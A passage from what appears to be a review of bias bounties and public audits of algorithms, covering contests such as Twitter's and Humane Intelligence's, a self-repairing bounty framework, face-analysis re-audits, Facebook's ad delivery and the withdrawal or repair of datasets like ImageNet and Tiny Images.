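| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Varies with the bias found | Test clients' language models in private |
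| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | $9,900–10,000 per contest | Worked on datasets, detection tools and recommendations |

The Defense Department's contest was the most similar to Twitter's. US participants spent a month and a half looking for discriminatory answers through an ordinary chat window. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize. The biases he found included discrimination against pregnant women and a tendency to assume that senior officers were men. The department had announced a second contest, but Kucenko and colleagues found no information about it.

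The other two non-profit programmes were closer to data-science competitions than to audits. Entrants to the Bias Buccaneers contest built new models rather than examining one already in use, though they were scored on whether their models were equally accurate for different groups. Humane Intelligence's second contest asked for software to detect extremist images, and its third concerned where to plant trees in India. These contests can't show whether a bounty improves a deployed product.

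Three of the five programmes go back to the same small group of people, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Organisers of Twitter's contest founded Bias Buccaneers, which later became Humane Intelligence.

The research firm Forrester predicted that many large companies would offer bias bounties in 2022. Three years later, Kucenko and colleagues wrote that Twitter was still the only company to have run one on its own AI tool. Companies may worry that offering a bounty amounts to admitting bias, or that they will have to check many weak reports. Bad publicity is also a realistic fear, since one headline about Twitter's contest called its algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic.

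Prize money and open entry don't ensure that affected people take part. Four of the five programmes were open to the public, but most of the winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. David Barnard-Wills of the consultancy Trilateral Research told Tech Monitor that the language of hacking could put off people who suffer discrimination. In a workshop that Kucenko and colleagues describe, queer participants worried that entrants might have to reveal private information or view abusive material. The workshop's organisers argued that bounties could not be effective unless the affected communities owned them. That is probably too strong, since Twitter's contest found new problems. But a company that chooses the target, the rules and the judges has an obvious conflict of interest.

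### Humane Intelligence after 2024

When Humane Intelligence launched its first contest in 2024, it planned ten bounties over the following year. Its *Bias Bounty* page lists four sets of contests up to the end of 2025, but the non-profit refers to its "first ten challenges", apparently counting some difficulty levels and tracks separately. The fourth set, in October and November 2025, covered how well video-conferencing software serves neurodivergent people and the role of AI that tries to detect emotions.

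According to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*, Chowdhury stepped down as chief executive of the non-profit in 2025 and set up a separate company with the same name. The non-profit closed its last self-hosted bounty that November and moved the programme to Zindi, a data-science platform with users in more than 185 countries. The non-profit expected the move to cut costs, standardise scoring and attract people without advanced degrees.

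Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) had $10,000 in prizes and was due to run from 28 August to 31 October 2026. Entrants were to measure what is missing from Overture Maps, an open map dataset, and whether the gaps are worst in places exposed to heat, wildfire or drought. Emergency services can depend on such maps. The contest audits a dataset rather than an AI model. The organisers rank entrants by how closely they match coverage scores calculated in advance. An automatic bias scorecard does not affect the ranking, and only $500 is set aside for the best discovery of a bias that the scorecard missed.

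The non-profit was also planning contests with Tattle Civic Tech, on moderating intimate images, and with Digital Green, whose AI assistant FarmerChat advises small farmers in Africa and India. The FarmerChat contest could be a better test of whether bounties work, because people use the product and Digital Green could change it.

The survey by Kucenko and colleagues mentions no model that a developer changed because of a bounty. They did not set out to measure effects, and a company may fix a model without announcing it. Still, organisers whose bounty had led to a fix would have good reason to publicise it. Organisers could find out whether bounties lead to fixes by publishing each finding with the developer's response, then rerunning the winning tests a few months later.

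### A bounty that repairs the model

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a bounty in which each successful entry automatically changes the model. The bounty is for models whose answers can be marked right or wrong, and they define bias narrowly as making more mistakes on some group than necessary.

A participant, or "bias hunter", submits a rule that identifies a group and a model that makes fewer mistakes on that group than the existing model does. The new model shows that improvement is possible, which isn't certain otherwise because some groups, such as photographs of partly covered faces, may be hard for any model. But people who have suffered from the bias can't enter unless they can build a model or find someone who can.

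The organiser checks the submission on data that the hunters haven't seen. If the new model does well enough, the system adopts it for that group and keeps the old one for everyone else. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the population and the new model cuts its error rate from 30% to 10%. For 10,000 people, the result is:

| | People | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
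| Everyone else | 9,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,200 (12%) | 1,000 (10%) |

The total error rate falls by 2 percentage points, which is the group's share of the population multiplied by the improvement within the group (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), and nobody else's predictions get worse.

A later submission could undo an earlier gain if the groups overlap. For example, a model that works better for people over 60 overall might work worse for older women, whom a previous submission had helped. To prevent this, the full version of the framework can return a group to an earlier model that worked better for it. Groups therefore keep their gains from accepted submissions, apart from small statistical errors.

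Accepted submissions must eventually run out, because an error rate can't fall below zero. If the rate starts at 12% and each accepted submission removes at least 1 percentage point, the system can accept at most 12. An organiser who pays $5,000 per point removed would therefore owe at most $60,000. When accepted submissions run out, either the model is about as accurate as the available information allows, or no participant can find a large enough improvement.

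The check requires a lot of data. Each verdict tells hunters something about the hidden test cases, and someone who kept adjusting a submission could end up with a model that suits those cases and no others. The framework therefore reveals only whether it has accepted a submission. Let U be the maximum number of submissions, δ the acceptable risk that the check fails, and ε the size of improvement that it must never reject. The number of test cases that guarantees a reliable check is

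n = 65 × ln(2U / δ) / ε³

For 1,000 submissions, a 5% risk and improvements of 2 points, this is

65 × ln(40,000) / 0.000008 = about 86 million

Globus-Harris and colleagues say that more elaborate methods would reduce the number by a factor of √(1/ε), which is about seven here and still leaves some 12 million. This much data protects against the worst possible hunters, so a real bounty could use far less, but it would lose the mathematical guarantee.

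Costanza-Chock's objection also applies more strongly to this framework. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying hunters in proportion to the drop in total error, so the same improvement in a group one-twentieth the size would earn one-twentieth as much. In the 2-point example, a submission passes the check only if it lowers total error on the test data by at least 1.5 points. A fix for a group that made up 1% of those cases could never qualify, because removing every mistake on that group would lower total error by at most 1 point. An organiser who wants to help small groups would need a separate bounty with its own test data.

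The method also can't find people who are missing from the data. Suppose a hospital's records contain only 20 patients from a linguistic minority, all of whom speak fluent English. A model might look accurate for that minority, even on test cases held back from the same records. A hunter could bring new records, but the organiser would have no hidden data from the same source to check whether the hunter had picked favourable examples. Nor does the method supply details that the hospital never recorded about each person, such as a test result. However, if many hunters fail to reduce a group's high error rate, this suggests that the organiser needs better data.

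The framework has had only a small trial with people, a class exercise for 83 students in 36 teams. Those who combined their own analysis with automated methods did better than those who relied on algorithms alone, which suggests that human judgement helps in choosing where to look. But a class exercise does not show whether a company would use outsiders' submissions to change a commercial model.

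### What a crowd notices, and what it accepts

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people can help decide which biases deserve attention. Starting from a US government survey of how people spend their time, they had GPT-5.4 write everyday situations with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The same model then role-played 20 invented people from each group, defined by race, gender identity or political views, and made a choice as each person.

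The team kept a case if the groups' choices differed significantly. If they didn't, the software could write up to three more situations. Four independent tries at a 5% significance level would produce at least one significant difference by chance about 19% of the time, so the collection can't show how common such bias is. But most of the differences are probably real, because when the team repeated 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in broadly the same order in 93% and 94% of them, respectively.

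The final collection had 506 cases. Non-binary characters, for example, repeatedly chose the more private option, and very conservative characters often preferred paper to digital tools. In nearly half of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, although the model had given them different backgrounds and personalities.

The researchers then paid 500 American adults to choose which case in a pair most needed a review for bias. They made 8,010 choices among the 306 cases. When different people judged the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The combined choices still contained some information, ranking 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below, compared with about 17 in total when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

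The participants gave priority to decisions with serious consequences and to cases where everyone in a group acted alike. The size of the gap mattered only for political views, where its correlation with priority was a modest 0.26. The area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. An auditor who tests only hiring and health care, or who ranks findings only by the size of the gap, would therefore miss some of what people care about. For example, one participant objected that a scene at a fishing tournament made Native Americans look less sociable than Hispanic people.

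The written explanations also showed that many participants asked whether a difference seemed realistic and that some judged this by their own stereotypes, which is a serious weakness. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger approached, one person complained that the AI had portrayed women as fearful, while another thought the behaviour fitted. When male characters called a child's caregivers more often than female ones, a participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children. Participants gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority overall, even when every non-binary character made the same choice.

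Software had already found these biases, and the instructions told participants that the differences were statistically significant. The study therefore tests a crowd's ability to set priorities rather than to notice a problem for itself, as Twitter's users did in 2020. The participants were also not a representative sample of the public or of the groups portrayed.

Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping minority opinions alongside the overall ranking and recruiting people from the groups concerned. Both are sensible, because a majority vote tends to miss stereotypes that most voters share. A crowd is more useful for suggesting problems and explaining why they matter than for measuring them, so auditors should measure the gap themselves. They also should not drop a case just because most people find it believable.

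## Do companies fix what public audits find?

Some companies fix at least the particular fault that an audit reported. The best evidence comes from face-analysis software, because researchers retested the same products after the companies had updated them. There is much less evidence of broader or lasting repairs, and it is often unclear whether the audit prompted the change.

### Gender Shades and its re-audit

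*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three online services that classify a face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold them to developers. Existing collections of test faces contained few women with dark skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, about 271 people.

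The products had overall error rates of 6.3% to 12.1% in spring 2017, but they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs from African parliaments could have explained some of this gap, so *Gender Shades* also reports results for South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and consistent. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors on the South African pictures were on darker-skinned women.

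The auditors gave the companies advance notice, as security researchers do when they find a flaw. They sent all three the paper, with the company names removed, on 19 December 2017 and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same faces through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives each product's error rate for darker-skinned women.

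| Product | 2017 | August 2018 | Fall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | unknown |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | unknown |

The "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error" in Raji and Buolamwini's summary is measured in percentage points. In relative terms, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 93%, Face++'s by 88% and IBM's by about half. Microsoft went from misclassifying roughly 56 of these women to about four. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making their products worse for everyone else.

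IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured in their re-audit. The rates differed because IBM counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Gender Shades probably helped. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their updates, and the largest improvements were for the group that the audit had highlighted. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

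The re-audit covers only five companies, and Buolamwini and Gebru chose the three they first audited partly for their market share, not at random. The other two, Amazon and Kairos, also knew about the problem. The founder of Kairos had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and the American Civil Liberties Union had tested and criticised Amazon's face-recognition service. Amazon and Kairos had the highest error rates for darker-skinned women in 2018, but even if the audit had made no difference, two companies picked at random from the five would be the worst two one time in ten.

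Comparing trends would be more convincing than comparing final scores, but no 2017 results exist for Amazon or Kairos. Both companies might have been improving as fast as the others from a worse start, though this is unlikely for Amazon. The three audited products' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points. If Amazon's had fallen as much, it would have been about 54% in 2017, which is worse than random guessing. Kairos's would have been 45%, which is possible but well above the highest rate that Gender Shades recorded. General progress in the industry could therefore explain part of the change, but probably not all of it.

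Planned upgrades are harder to rule out as an explanation. IBM's 66 days is a short time to collect data, retrain a model and release it, so the company may already have been working on a new version. The audit could still have led IBM to release it sooner or to focus more on darker-skinned women. Face++ improved the most, although its owner said the least about the audit. Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language statements and American media, so they may have missed a response in Chinese.

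The companies might also have tuned their products to the test. The auditors' photographs were still private during the re-audit, but the paper explained how to assemble the collection, and IBM followed its method. Testing the products on different faces would show whether the improvement was real. Outsiders can no longer simply repeat the original test, because the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has stopped distributing the photographs. Many of them now fall under European data-protection law, according to the League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, which offers the products' original outputs instead.

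The audit probably made the companies act sooner and showed them where to look. It is unknown how many of the points in the table are due to it.

### Good on gender, poor on age

A later audit, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), used different faces. In October 2019 it tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of celebrities, and measured the gap in accuracy between the subgroups that each product handled best and worst.

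On gender classification, the gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. Amazon's product had misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women 14 months earlier, and Raji and Buolamwini published that figure, naming Amazon, between the two tests. Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had named, had a gap of 19.10 points.

This makes it less likely that the companies had merely fitted their products to one set of parliamentarians. The check is imperfect because pictures of celebrities are common on the web, and the companies may have trained on some of them. The contrast with Clarifai also supports the idea that public naming matters, though it adds only one company to the comparison.

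Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points on age, which the two earlier audits had not examined. Judging age is harder than choosing between two labels, so there is more room for a gap, and without an earlier test nobody knows whether the gap had been shrinking. Still, both companies had almost eliminated the gap the earlier audits reported without fixing whatever had let it go unnoticed, and they were selling products with a very large gap on another task, often for the same faces.

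Face matching can do more harm than gender classification, because a false match can lead police to the wrong person, whereas a wrong gender label is usually an insult or an inconvenience. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

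Raji and colleagues warn that audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect. A company that learns its product fails on darker faces will want more pictures of darker faces. IBM responded to Gender Shades by building a more diverse collection from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. If police use the product for surveillance, the people it used to misread may not want it to become more accurate.

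For those critics, the events of June 2020 mattered more than any error rate. During the protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused sales to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) note in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that many organisations cited Gender Shades when they suspended the sale or use of the technology. The audit gave the three companies a reason to stop, but they had known about it for more than two years, so the protests seem to explain the timing.

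### Repairing a health-care algorithm with its maker

Auditors can get a repair without publicly naming the company. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit in *Science* of an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. They did not name the algorithm's maker, but news reports soon identified it as the health-services company Optum.

The team had unusual access to data, as a large hospital had given them its patients' scores, diagnoses and costs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in future and used this as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower scores than their health warranted. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than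 white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients automatically considered from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm's flaw was that it was designed to predict costs. It predicted them about equally well for both groups, so an audit that checked only the accuracy of its predictions would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer's team then approached the maker, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, as the team suggested, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

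The cause of this improvement is much clearer than in the face-analysis case. The team changed what the algorithm predicted and compared the results on the same patients, so industry trends can't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show how many hospitals received a corrected version, or whether more Black patients got extra care. Outsiders can't buy a hospital's patient scores to find out, whereas face-analysis auditors could buy access to the new product and test it.

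### Audits and lawsuits over Facebook's ads

Facebook changed its advertising system in several steps, under pressure from journalists, researchers, campaigners and the US government. In 2016 ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude people from seeing a housing ad by "ethnic affinity". Facebook removed some of these exclusion options, and in a 2019 settlement with fair-housing campaigners it agreed to restrict how advertisers could target ads for housing, jobs and credit.

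Those changes limited what advertisers could ask for but did not address how Facebook itself chose who saw an ad. When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development took action against Facebook in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that this stage caused discrimination.

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, keeping the audience and budget the same and changing only the content. Facebook reports the location of the people who see an ad, but not their race. The team therefore used voter records to build audiences in which Black and white people came from different areas, and inferred race from location.

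Ads for lumber jobs reached audiences that were up to 72% white and 90% male. Audiences were up to 85% women for supermarket cashier ads and up to 75% Black for taxi job ads. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black.

Users' clicks could explain part of this, since Facebook shows an ad more often to the kinds of people who respond to it. To test this, the team made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered the ads differently, so the skew must have come at least partly from its automatic analysis of the images. The audience also depended on the budget. For the same ad, it was over 55% male with a very small budget and under 45% male with a large one, apparently because advertisers compete harder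 for women's attention.

The 2019 restrictions had meanwhile led to a partial fix that didn't work well. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool found people similar to those on an advertiser's list. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook offered a version called Special Ad Audiences that did not use characteristics such as age and sex. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) compared the two using lists of people of one race. With a list of 10,000 Black voters, the Lookalike audience included 61% of a much larger group of Black voters and 16% of a similar group of white voters. The Special Ad audience showed nearly the same skew. The auditors could check only people in North Carolina, so they call the result suggestive.

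The housing case ended in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build a system that reduces disparities in who sees housing ads. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the requirement to build the system mattered more. Meta and the Justice Department later agreed on numerical targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026.

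This was not due to the audits alone. Government investigators, who had powers that no researcher has, were pursuing Facebook before Ali and colleagues published. But the settlement dealt with the stage of the process that Ali and colleagues had shown to be skewed.

### Did Meta's repair work?

Meta calls its repair the Variance Reduction System. When an advertiser labels an ad as housing, the system compares the people who see it with the people who could have seen it. It then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer together. The measure it tries to reduce is

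variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's expected share of views − group's actual share|

If women and men should each account for half of the views but women account for 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the share of views that would have to move from women to men. The settlement requires a variance of 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and by estimated race for 81% of them.

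Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help by running pairs of identical ads, one labelled as housing and one not. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, universities and insurance. Each ad ran for a day with a budget of $20. With six ads and three audiences, they ran 18 pairs to test for race and 18 to test for sex.

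Without the system, racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, variance was below 5% in 15 pairs and no higher than 10% in the other three. Variance by sex was mostly low even without the system.

These numbers probably make the system look slightly better than it is. Only Meta knows each group's expected share, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that the system had adjusted. If the system had pushed every ad towards the same wrong target, the variance would still have looked small. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is rough but see no better one available to outsiders. At the least, ads for golf and for a Black hair product reached similar audiences with the housing label and very different ones without it.

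Meta's repair also reduced the labelled ads' reach by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less, including the group that had supposedly been underserved. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a poor result for a policy meant to help more people learn about housing. Imana and colleagues tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups instead. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so the loss isn't an unavoidable result of making ad delivery fairer.

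Meta had voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair-product ad on three audiences.

| Label on the ad | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The voluntary version barely changed who saw the ad. The test used a single ad unrelated to jobs, so it doesn't show how that version affects real job ads. Still, the company described both versions as the same system, and it worked properly only where a court could enforce a target. This is the best evidence in this area that legal pressure achieves more than a voluntary commitment.

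Even the enforceable targets leave gaps. The settlement counts views, not people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as perfectly equal. It also gives equal weight to every ad with enough views, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political ads to find out how much this could matter. If a company left the largest 19% unadjusted, as the racial target would permit, the system would not apply to 78.9% of all views. They don't show that Meta does this, and the reviewer who checks compliance has only the figures Meta supplies.

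Court oversight was due to expire in June 2026. The federal government now opposes liability for unequal outcomes, so a new agreement of this kind looks unlikely for now, and Meta would risk less by letting the housing version decline to the level of the voluntary one. Imana and colleagues' method needs only an advertiser's account, so anyone could check whether that had happened for a few hundred dollars.

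### Forty campaigns to abandon an algorithm

Some audits lead a company or government to drop the system instead of repairing it. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns to have an algorithm abandoned, 16 of them outside the United States. The organisations responsible had dropped 24 of the systems, including Twitter's cropping tool, and were still using the rest.

The 60% success rate in this sample can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed in general, because of how Johnson and colleagues chose the cases. They looked for cases in databases of AI incidents, through experts and with web searches, including one for "algorithm abandonment". They then chose 40 that covered a range of uses and had enough public documentation to build a timeline, and stopped when new cases no longer added new themes. This is a sensible way to learn how campaigns unfold, which was their aim. But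 successful campaigns tend to leave news reports, court rulings and official statements, while one that a company ignores may leave a few social media posts. If successful campaigns were four and a half times as likely to be chosen, a true success rate of 25% would produce 24 successes in 40. The sample could also understate the success rate, because companies sometimes drop a product quietly.

The study also defines success generously. It counts PredPol, a system for predicting where crime will happen, as abandoned because at least one of the dozens of American police departments that used it stopped. Many of the campaigns involved no audit in the strict sense. They began when someone discovered that a system existed, or shared a single disturbing exchange with a chatbot.

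The cases show that organisations respond in different ways. Oregon's human services department halted its tool for screening child-welfare reports two weeks after the Associated Press reported on a similar risk-scoring tool. The Oregon project had been running for four years. Epic, which sells hospital software, rebuilt its sepsis prediction model after outside researchers found flaws, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data. Zoom responded to a complaint that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for darker-skinned users only after a post about it went viral. It then invited the post's author to a private call, so no one else could tell what it had promised.

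Most organisations that abandoned a system did so by choice. Courts could force the others to stop, but this took years and a lot of work. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to overturn cuts to home care.

Abandoning or repairing a system doesn't undo the decisions already made with it. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations never revisited their old decisions. Employers did not reconsider rejected résumés, and agencies did not reopen closed child-welfare cases. British exam boards were an exception and replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, three people whose care an algorithm had cut shared a settlement of $460,000, while hundreds of others in the same position received nothing. An auditor who wants a remedy for people already affected has to ask for it separately.

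### Language and image models

Few repairs to language and image models are well documented. There seems to be no clear case from 2025 or 2026 in which outsiders audited a named model for bias, its developer attributed a change to the audit, and a later outside test confirmed the change. Developers may well be responding to audits without announcing it. They also run their own bias tests, replace their models often and change many things at once, so an outsider who finds that a gap has disappeared can rarely tell why.

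The reversal that Gao and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and newer hiring models shows the problem. Developers may have heard complaints about bias against Black and female candidates and trained too hard against it, or the reversal may be a side effect of general training to be helpful and inoffensive. We can't tell which without knowing what the developers were trying to change, and they haven't published that.

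The clearest example of overcorrection is Google's Gemini chatbot. Image generators had a reputation for drawing mostly white men when a prompt asked for a doctor or a chief executive, and Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. In February 2024, users discovered that it did the same for Nazi-era German soldiers. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people within days and explained that the tuning had failed to allow for prompts where a range of people was plainly wrong.

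A narrow audit can encourage developers to overcorrect. If an auditor reports only how often a model draws women as doctors, a developer can improve the score by adding women to every picture. A re-audit should therefore test for gaps in both directions and include some prompts where a balanced result would be wrong. It should also keep part of its test private, so that the developer has to fix the behaviour and not just the examples. The face-analysis audits kept their tests private almost by accident, when they withheld the photographs in 2018 and switched to new faces a year later.

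## What happens to a dataset after an audit finds fault with it?

The makers of a faulty dataset can repair it, withdraw it, or withdraw it temporarily and release a corrected version. None of these changes the copies that people have already downloaded or the models they have trained on them.

| Dataset | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Insults and guesses used as labels for people | Its makers deleted most of the categories for people |
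| Tiny Images | Slurs used as labels | Its makers withdrew it permanently |
| LAION-5B | Links to child abuse images | Its makers withdrew it and released a corrected version eight months later |

### ImageNet deletes most of its categories for people

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled images that researchers have used since 2009 to train and test image-recognition models. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, searched the web for matching pictures, and paid online workers to check them. Of the 21,841 categories, 2,832 described people.

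Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed those 2,832 categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. The team included some of ImageNet's creators, so this was not an outside audit. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of the categories (56%) as ones that might cause offence. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports that 438 of these, such as slurs, were offensive in any context, and 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning they could offend if misapplied. "Orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" were among the sensitive categories.

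The team then asked online workers to rate how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239 categories, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored 4 or more. Categories such as "philanthropist" can't be recognised from a photograph, and they also create stereotypes. A search for "Bahamian" returns the most distinctive pictures, so most of ImageNet's Bahamians wore traditional costume, and a model trained on those pictures would learn that Bahamians typically dress that way.

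The official download now leaves out the offensive and non-visual categories, according to ImageNet (2021). This removed about 1.04 million images but did not affect the 1,000-category subset that most researchers use, though that subset has only three categories for people. It also did not change who appears in the remaining categories. Yang and colleagues planned a tool that would let users balance a category by gender, skin colour or age, but Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found that "rapper" still contained only pictures of Black men. They also found 25,593 images from deleted categories that remained under other labels. Some pictures once labelled "lover", for example, were still there under "bosom".

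### Did outside critics prompt the repair?

The best-known criticism of ImageNet came from Kate Crawford, a researcher, and Trevor Paglen, an artist. Their website, ImageNet Roulette, showed people which ImageNet labels a model gave their photographs. It spread widely from 16 September 2019, when news coverage linked it to an exhibition in Milan. Euronews' *Everyday people* (2019) describes the reaction. The ImageNet team announced its removals on 17 September, and Crawford and Paglen said their project had "achieved its aims".

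The viral website can't have started the review. Yang and colleagues say that they began the work in September 2018 and carried it out alone. They disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, the same month that Crawford and Paglen noticed pictures of people disappearing, and submitted their paper in August. The website may still explain why the team announced its results before peer reviewers had finished with the paper.

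Earlier criticism probably mattered. The team's paper mentions people who had reported slurs in the categories and cites outside studies of bias in models trained on ImageNet, as well as Gender Shades. But the Roulette website showed millions of people who had never heard of ImageNet what was in it, which the paper could not have done.

### Few models used the repaired version

Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models trained on some version of the full ImageNet, all from a popular library of pretrained image models. Developers trained 20 of these after the repaired version came out, but used that version for only one. Another 24 models used the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offers, and most of the rest used copies that Google or Microsoft had adapted for internal use.

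Crawford had been one of ImageNet's leading critics, but anyone can check these counts. Developers often release several sizes of the same model, and the 20 newer models belong to only five families, one of which used the repaired data. That is still low uptake for data that is free to download. Developers probably keep the old version because they already have it and because changing the training data would make new models harder to compare with earlier ones.

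The repair didn't spread to related datasets either. *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) reports that the Chinese company Tencent's collection, which relied on WordNet as ImageNet did, still had at least 315 of the categories the ImageNet team had flagged.

### MIT withdraws Tiny Images

The same audit led to the end of Tiny Images, a collection of almost 80 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures made by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They had automatically collected images for about 76,000 WordNet nouns, and nobody had removed the slurs from the list. Prabhu and Birhane found pictures filed under racist and misogynistic terms, including the N-word.

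The auditors recommended deleting the offensive categories, as ImageNet's makers had done. MIT at first seemed to agree. According to Robitzki in Futurism, Antonio Torralba, one of the dataset's creators, told The Register, a technology news site, that it was offline so that his team could remove the offending material. MIT then made the withdrawal permanent. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), it apologised and explained that even a manual check could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image, because there were too many images and they were too small for people to recognise reliably. MIT also asked researchers to delete their copies.

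This is a good reason not to promise a perfectly clean dataset, but it doesn't explain why MIT couldn't make a better one. Someone can find a slur in a list of category names without looking at the pictures. Twelve students had reviewed ImageNet's categories for people, and a larger group could have checked 76,000 nouns. But offensive pictures would have remained under harmless labels, and MIT may reasonably have decided that an ageing dataset of tiny pictures wasn't worth the work.

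MIT withdrew the dataset soon after the audit, but partly because of press coverage. The Next Web reports that MIT acted after The Register contacted it, and Prabhu and Birhane also describe the withdrawal as a response to the media. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), credits the audit with further results, including PASS, a new image dataset without people, and ImageNet's decision to blur faces. The claim about ImageNet is doubtful, because its team had listed face-blurring among its projects in October 2019, months before the audit appeared.

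### Withdrawn data in new papers

Taking down the official copy of a dataset often has little effect on its use. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied what happened to two datasets that their makers withdrew in 2019. DukeMTMC contained surveillance video of people on Duke University's campus, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. An investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace had criticised both, mainly over privacy and surveillance, not bias.

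Peng and colleagues searched for papers that cited either dataset or something derived from it, and read a fifth of those they found. A derived dataset might contain cropped versions of the original pictures, or the same pictures with new labels.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 2 | 5 |
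| Online repositories still offering models trained on it | none found | 20 |

DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M clearly remained in use after they were withdrawn. If the sample is typical, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC about 365 times and MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times. The true totals are probably higher, because the search missed some derived datasets. Some of the researchers may have started work before the withdrawals, and the numbers might have been higher if the datasets had not been withdrawn.

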